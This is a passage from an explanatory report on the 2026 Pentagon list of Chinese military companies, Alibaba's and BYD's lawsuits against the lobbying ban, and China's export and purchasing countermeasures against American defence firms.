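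For example, an aircraft maker that hires a Washington firm for tax advice can keep its Pentagon contracts if the firm lobbies for Alibaba and no other listed company. If the firm also lobbies for Tencent, the aircraft maker is still ineligible, because the order doesn't cover Tencent. A firm with defence clients can therefore take Alibaba back as a client but has to keep refusing the other listed companies.

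The order's narrowness is probably weak evidence of how strong the constitutional argument is, because in 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited federal judges' power to suspend a government policy for people who have not sued. Other listed companies have to bring their own cases, even if the ban harms them in the same way.

Lee's view of the strength of Alibaba's case is less clear, because Baptista and Chen describe the effect of her order but not her reasoning. *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026), a Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar, does the same. Federal courts in California can grant an injunction without finding that a company is likely to win, if its case raises serious questions and it would suffer much more from waiting than the government would from an injunction. So Lee did not have to conclude that the ban is probably unconstitutional.

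Alibaba also had an easier time than WuXi proving irreparable harm. Courts generally treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so a company that makes a good First Amendment argument does not have to document lost sales.

Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, called the injunction "a symbolic and procedural win". She expected little financial effect from either the ban or the injunction, because Alibaba does negligible business in the United States. In her view, the listing could still deter American institutional investors and corporate partners. The injunction is more useful to Alibaba politically, because the company can again hire experienced lobbyists to argue against the listing.

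Those lobbyists may hesitate to take Alibaba back, because if an appeals court lifted the injunction, they would have to drop it again or put their defence clients' contracts at risk. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which gives it until late December, and no appeal had been reported by early December.

### Is the lobbying ban constitutional?

Alibaba argues that the ban has deprived it of "its voice across the whole of its dealings with the federal government", including on laws and regulations unrelated to defence. Alibaba may still speak for itself, but the government has made it very expensive for others to speak on its behalf, which the company says has much the same effect as forbidding it to speak.

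That is somewhat overstated, because Alibaba can send its own employees to Congress or hire lobbyists who have no defence contractors as clients. But the ban is much broader than a conflict-of-interest rule needs to be. The government has good reason to prevent a lobbyist who advises both a missile maker and a listed company from passing on secrets. It has much less reason to worry about a firm that gives the missile maker tax advice and lobbies for Alibaba on customs rules, which the ban also covers. Skadden notes that Congress let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban if he notifies lawmakers, though the waiver is at his discretion and Alibaba is not entitled to one.

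The government's best defence is probably that it may choose its own contractors. It could argue that nobody has a right to a Pentagon contract, and that it can ask companies that want one to avoid advisers who also work for Chinese military companies. Two Republican members of Congress, John Moolenaar and Elise Stefanik, urged Hegseth in June to enforce the ban strictly. They wrote that contractors must avoid lobbyists who "simultaneously advance the interests" of companies serving the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions.

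Their letter could help either side. It describes a concern about divided loyalty, which the government is allowed to address. It also suggests that the objection to these lobbyists is whom they speak for, and courts are suspicious of laws that burden speech for that reason. But a letter from two members, written long after Congress passed the ban, is weak evidence of what Congress intended.

Alibaba's case is also harder because its parent company is foreign. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American companies have these rights even when foreigners own them, which may be why Alibaba's American subsidiary joined the lawsuit.

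### What would get Alibaba off the list?

The court will decide separately whether to remove Alibaba from the list, according to Morningstar's report of the October order. That part of the case had barely begun by the end of August. The Pentagon had produced the administrative record but had not answered the complaint, and the two sides were still settling the deadline for its answer.

On 13 and 20 August, Alibaba sent Lee recent decisions from other cases, probably the WuXi ruling and one of the two appeals rulings that followed it. None of these Washington rulings binds Lee, but she has few others to consult.

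If Lee treats each finding as enough on its own to support the listing, as the judge in WuXi's case did, Alibaba has to defeat both the SASAC finding and the MIIT finding, which have different weaknesses.

Alibaba could challenge the SASAC finding on legal grounds alone. The Pentagon called Alibaba "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, and the WuXi judge doubted that the statute covers indirect affiliation. If Lee shares that doubt, the finding could fail regardless of what the Pentagon's internal report contains. The argument doesn't apply to the MIIT finding, because the Pentagon did not describe that affiliation as indirect.

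Alibaba's argument that a regulator is not an affiliate works against the MIIT finding only if the company and the ministry have no closer relationship, such as joint research. Alibaba may also argue that a contributor must actually contribute something, a reading the Pentagon accepted in DJI's case. The internal report would then have to identify a contribution as well as a tie. This would not affect the SASAC finding, because the state-ties route requires no contribution.

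The table gives hypothetical examples of what the Pentagon's internal report might contain.

| Finding | Probably too weak | Probably strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Alibaba sells cloud services to China Mobile on ordinary commercial terms | Alibaba runs a joint venture with a company that SASAC owns, and the report describes both firms' roles correctly |
| Affiliation with MIIT | Alibaba holds the ministry's licences and follows its rules | Alibaba and the ministry run a research project together, and its results go to arms makers |

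The joint venture in the table resembles Qianxun, Alibaba's satellite-positioning venture with Norinco. Even that example would not count if Lee decided that the law does not cover indirect ties.

The cybersecurity partnership that MIIT suspended in 2021 is harder for Alibaba to dismiss, because it went beyond regulation. If the report cites it, Alibaba could answer that sharing warnings about software flaws is not a "close" association. Thin evidence might be enough for the Pentagon, as it was in DJI's appeal, but describing the lapsed partnership as current would repeat the kind of mistake that lost it the WuXi case.

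The report may also contain classified evidence, such as the intelligence behind the White House memo on Alibaba, which Lee could read but the company might never see.

Alibaba's complaint about procedure may be its best claim. Alibaba sent officials written material before the listing, but under the Hesai ruling the Pentagon should also have shown it the unclassified evidence before then. The Pentagon gave Alibaba the record on 30 July, more than seven weeks after the listing. Unless the Pentagon had disclosed the main documents earlier, it seems to have repeated the mistake it made with Hesai. However, Hesai stayed on the list even though it won on this point.

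The vagueness claim looks weaker. "Close formal or informal association" is loose, but courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and Alibaba has not been accused of breaking a rule it could not understand.

Alibaba is more likely to win than it was in June, mainly because of the August rulings. If it wins, the court will most likely order the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon could then list Alibaba again with a better explanation. The Pentagon could also replace the June decision with a new one before Lee rules, as it did during Hesai's lawsuit.

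### BYD's narrower lawsuit

BYD sounded the most combative of the three companies at first. Its executive vice-president, Stella Li, promised to use every legal "weapon" and called the listing a false claim meant to hinder BYD because of its international success, according to Electrek's *BYD threatens to sue Trump administration over Pentagon military list* (2026).

In September, two BYD subsidiaries followed with a more modest lawsuit against the Pentagon, arguing that the lobbying ban violates BYD's First Amendment rights. Baptista and Chen do not mention any challenge to the listing itself. If the suit is limited to lobbying, winning it would not remove BYD from the list.

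A case about lobbying lets BYD avoid a ruling on its ties to the Chinese state, which it could lose because it received subsidies from a military-civil fusion zone. The subsidiaries, if they are American companies, may also be better able than the Chinese parent to claim First Amendment rights. But BYD would probably not get to see the Pentagon's internal report, which WuXi and Alibaba obtained by challenging their listings.

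Lee's October order should help BYD's argument, since both companies object to the same law on the same constitutional ground. But it does not decide BYD's case, and another judge could disagree with her.

### Baidu and the other new names

Baidu rejected the listing in June, but Baptista and Chen did not name it in late October among the companies taking legal action. Their list also omits the memory-chip maker CXMT, which sued in August, so Baidu's absence does not prove that it hasn't sued.

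Baidu has a good reason to wait to sue. Its entry on the list matches Alibaba's, so if Lee rejects either finding on legal grounds, Baidu could use her reasoning without paying for the case. Companies generally have six years to challenge a federal agency's decision, so Baidu risks little by waiting. In the meantime, though, it remains subject to the lobbying ban and cannot see the evidence against it.

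Three of the 17 companies that WilmerHale counts as new parent-level listings are known to have sued: WuXi, Alibaba and, through its subsidiaries, BYD. The National reported that several of the newly listed companies had threatened legal action in June. CleanTechnica's *BYD Refutes “Chinese Military Company” Blacklist* (2026) reports that the carmaker NIO also responded publicly, but NIO is not known to have sued.

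Some of the other companies may be trying to get off the list quietly, since neither side has to announce a request for reconsideration. A lawsuit is public and expensive, and a judge could confirm the label. Suing may not be worth the risk for a company with few American customers and no lobbyists in Washington.

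## How did China respond, and what happened between the two governments?

On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon published its list, China banned exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to ten American companies. It also barred its government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. Most of these companies are arms makers or military suppliers that did little business with China, so the measures have probably cost them little. Xi Jinping still visited Washington in September, and no company is known to have been removed from the Pentagon's list through diplomacy.

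### Beijing's first statements

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, gave the first official reply on 9 June. He accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said China would do what was necessary to protect its companies, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) went further on 13 June, demanding that Washington revoke the listings "without delay" and threatening "resolute and effective countermeasures". It also accused the United States of disregarding the consensus that Trump and Xi had reached in Beijing in May, but did not say which part. ABC News' *China opposes US move to list top firms as military companies* (2026) reports summit results such as Chinese purchases of Boeing jets, but none concerning the Pentagon's list,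 so the ministry probably meant that the listings breached the spirit of the summit.

Neither ministry addressed the Pentagon's findings. SASAC and MIIT are Chinese government bodies, so Beijing should know what dealings they have with Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. But official protests rarely go into such detail, so the two ministries' protests are not useful evidence on whether the companies meet the legal definition.

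It was not obvious that Beijing would carry out its threat. When the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in January 2025, China protested but took no visible action, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026). Its writer had estimated the chance of retaliation this time at about 30%.

### The export ban on ten companies

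Two of the ten companies produce rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for electric cars, phones and missiles. MP Materials runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and the Pentagon invested $400 million in the company in 2025. USA Rare Earth is a newer producer with $1.6 billion in funding from the US Commerce Department.

The other eight are mostly military suppliers:

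- Red Cat Holdings and its subsidiary Teal Drones, which make drones
- Aveox, which makes electric motors
- IMSAR, a radar maker
- Jaia Robotics, which makes marine drones
- L3Harris Maritime Services
- Ball Aerospace, now part of BAE Systems
- Oshkosh Defense, which makes military vehicles.

MOFCOM banned exporters from sending these companies any dual-use goods and ordered them to stop shipments already under way. It also banned anyone outside China from passing on Chinese dual-use goods to them. A Malaysian distributor, for example, may not resell a controlled Chinese component to Red Cat. The Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) reported that exporters can apply for an exception if a sale is "genuinely necessary".

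Part of this ban already existed. CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on export controls, notes that in December 2024 China banned dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. That ban probably covered some of the ten companies. Reuters' *China adds US rare earth firms to export control list* (2026) describes the change as a move from export licences to a full ban. Both accounts can be right, since the earlier ban depended on the buyer or the use, while the new one covers any dual-use item the ten companies might order, including parts for civilian products.

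### The purchasing ban on 46 companies

China's finance ministry told government buyers, from central departments to provincial authorities, not to buy products made by 46 American companies. They include Lockheed Martin, Boeing's defence division and newer military technology companies such as Anduril and Shield AI. Subsidiaries inflate the number, as they do the Pentagon's total of 188. Lockheed Martin and its units account for six entries, General Dynamics for four and Raytheon for two. Another entry is a Lockheed–Raytheon joint venture for the Javelin missile.

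The finance ministry gave no reason for its ban. Three days later the commerce ministry linked both measures to the Pentagon's list, saying China had "no choice but to take countermeasures". It called all the American companies "military-related enterprises". It did not answer directly when asked whether the list would affect the results of the May summit.

The notice exempts American-owned businesses in China from the ban, although Wang (2026) writes at one point in *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms*, a China Daily article, that the ban stops the companies' subsidiaries from operating there.

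China used purchasing bans against European medical device makers in 2025, after the European Union shut Chinese manufacturers out of large contracts. According to Geopolitechs, China first used such bans against American companies after the Pentagon's June 2026 listing.

### How closely do the measures mirror the American list?

| | Pentagon's list | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers affected | Mainly the Pentagon and its contractors | All government bodies |
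| Subsidiaries in the buyer's country | Covered if a listed company controls them | Exempt |
| Exports to the named companies | No direct restriction | Ban on dual-use goods for ten companies |
| Published reasons | At most a few sentences per company | None for individual companies |
| Companies named | State arms makers and many commercial companies | Almost entirely military suppliers and rare-earth producers |

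China's purchasing ban resembles Section 1260H more closely than its export ban does, but it is weaker in one respect because it exempts products that listed American companies' subsidiaries make in China. A Chinese ministry can still buy those products, while the Pentagon cannot buy a bus from BYD's California subsidiary. The export ban has no equivalent in Section 1260H and is more like the US Commerce Department's Entity List.

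China chose a much narrower range of companies than the Pentagon had. It named no American carmaker, drug company or consumer technology company, though the Pentagon had listed BYD, WuXi AppTec and Alibaba. It named Boeing's defence division but not the airliner business, from which it had agreed in May to buy jets.

### Was Beijing holding back?

Chinese and American analysts saw China's response as measured. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told China Daily that the choice of specific companies and the exemption for American-owned businesses suggested pressure without escalation. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the focus on defence, where trade was already minimal. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense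 of Democracies called the response "serious, expected, and calibrated" in a Bloomberg article carried by Treasury & Risk (2026).

The choice of targets supports this reading, but Beijing's motive is less certain. Punishing a large American manufacturer or retailer would also have hurt its Chinese workers and suppliers, so Beijing may have been protecting its own economy as much as its relationship with Washington.

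The response was also tougher than in 2025, when China did not respond. Geopolitechs suggests several reasons: the Pentagon had extended its list to industries that Beijing considers central to its future, a listing now carried a contract ban, and China was frustrated by other American measures, including sanctions and telecoms restrictions. China may have chosen the rare-earth companies partly because the G7 countries had set targets on 17 June for reducing their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths. MOFCOM did not mention the targets, but the timing is consistent with this explanation.

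### What the measures cost

There is little evidence that the ban did serious damage. Both rare-earth companies say they had largely stopped using Chinese equipment and materials, according to Treasury & Risk. MP Materials (2026) reported that its output of neodymium-praseodymium, its main magnet material, rose 41% in the second quarter. But that quarter ended eight days after the ban, so the figure is almost no help in judging the ban's effect.

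Drone makers are more exposed. In *Beijing targets US defense and rare earth firms with new restrictions* (2026), Trivium China expected some of them to "feel the bite". McNabb (2026), in *China's Export Restrictions on Red Cat Highlight a Bigger Challenge*, thought production might not suffer immediately but manufacturers would have to examine every layer of their supply chains. Red Cat's shares fell about 23% in June, according to Asianet Newsable. This is weak evidence that the ban hurt the company, because investors were also worried about it issuing more shares, and the ban came in the last third of the month.

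The resale rule could also discourage legal trade. Ashley Zumwalt-Forbes of the Baker Institute, a Texas think tank, said in S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026) that traders would have to be sure Chinese material did not reach a listed company, even several steps down the supply chain. Some might abandon legal deals rather than take the risk. The Pentagon's list may similarly lead American contractors to avoid legal deals with Chinese suppliers. MOFCOM has since issued another announcement, No. 26, to make evasion harder, according to Adamas Intelligence's *China blacklists MP Materials and USA Rare Earth*.

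The 46 companies that China barred from government purchasing had even less to lose. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, so most could not have sold their main products there. Several were already under Chinese sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan. Geopolitechs lists two exceptions with some commercial business in China, the underwater engineering company Oceaneering and the thermal camera maker Teledyne FLIR, but says government purchases are a small part of that business.

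MOFCOM issued another set of rules on 22 June that could eventually matter more to ordinary American companies. The rules, reproduced in a Shenzhen government trade digest, let the ministry investigate foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese ones if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. Penalties include bans on trade and investment. The rules do not mention the Pentagon's list, but a company that dropped a Chinese supplier because of a listing could in principle face an investigation. A small customer would probably not do enough harm to be investigated.

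### From the July protests to the September summit

On 10 July, China's embassy in Washington repeated the accusation about the May consensus. *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms* (Seth, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the dispute was unlikely to harm Xi's planned visit. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article, but the sources' prediction proved correct.

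The two governments kept negotiating during the dispute. On 23 July the Pentagon updated a separate list, which covers foreign research institutions, and MOFCOM again protested. According to another Shenzhen digest, a MOFCOM official said the same day that the two sides were consulting on tariff cuts and would soon settle which products to include.

Xi's three-day visit ended on 25 September. The biggest policy announcement was a two-month extension of the trade truce, which had been due to expire in November, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes how the governments also launched a dialogue on AI but left their competition over technology unresolved. Technology restrictions are expected to come up in the next round of talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways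 from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

Xi may have raised the Pentagon's list in private, but he does not seem to have won any relief. Alibaba was still on the list when a judge ruled on the lobbying ban in October, and its removal would have been bigger news than the two-month extension of the truce.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, VOA reported. No agreement about the list had become public by early December. The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from the list that month, but it cited the August court order, which is enough to explain the removal without a diplomatic bargain.

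### The accusation about copying AI models

On 8 September, two weeks before that month's summit, three US security agencies also accused Alibaba and five other Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost.

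The accusation that Alibaba distilled an American model is one of commercial copying. A company could do this without ever dealing with the PLA, and copying a competitor is not a ground for listing under Section 1260H. DeepSeek faced the same accusation but was not on the June list. The accusation also came too late for the Pentagon to use in defending Alibaba's June listing in court.

The two disputes could still affect each other politically. An American official who believes that Alibaba copies American models is unlikely to argue for taking it off the list. The PLA might also benefit from a better Qwen model, however Alibaba made it, but that claim is about the consequences of copying and would need its own evidence.

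### Did the listing change the relationship?

Some Chinese experts think the listing damaged relations. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said that Washington's growing blacklists had "shattered bilateral trust", in the words of Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). He cited what he considers the list's arbitrary standards and lack of evidence. The WuXi ruling later gave that criticism some support, but a badly reasoned listing does not by itself show that relations got worse.

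FDD saw the list as a sign that the rivalry had never paused. It cited China's March 2026 five-year plan, which calls for closer integration of high-tech manufacturing and military capabilities, and the robots and other weapons that China displayed in 2025. These are good evidence that the competition predates the June list, but not that Alibaba, Baidu or BYD took part in its military side. FDD also warned that Beijing and investors would interpret American restraint as permission, and it wanted further trade measures.

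Later events suggest that the listing mostly reflected an existing rivalry. Xi still came to Washington, tariff talks continued, and the truce survived. The US government was also holding back elsewhere. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found no additions to the Commerce Department's Entity List since October 2025. The Commerce Department can choose when to add companies, whereas Congress requires the Pentagon to update its list every year, so the June publication is weak evidence of a general turn against China.

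China answered a Section 1260H update with sanctions for the first time. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told China Daily that such responses would form a "deterrence mechanism" and make Washington think twice. The Pentagon updated its research list a month later, which suggests that any deterrent effect was limited. Geopolitechs sees the purchasing ban as a warning to Washington that, if the dispute escalates, Beijing could target the many American companies outside the defence industry with business in China that depends on government purchasing.
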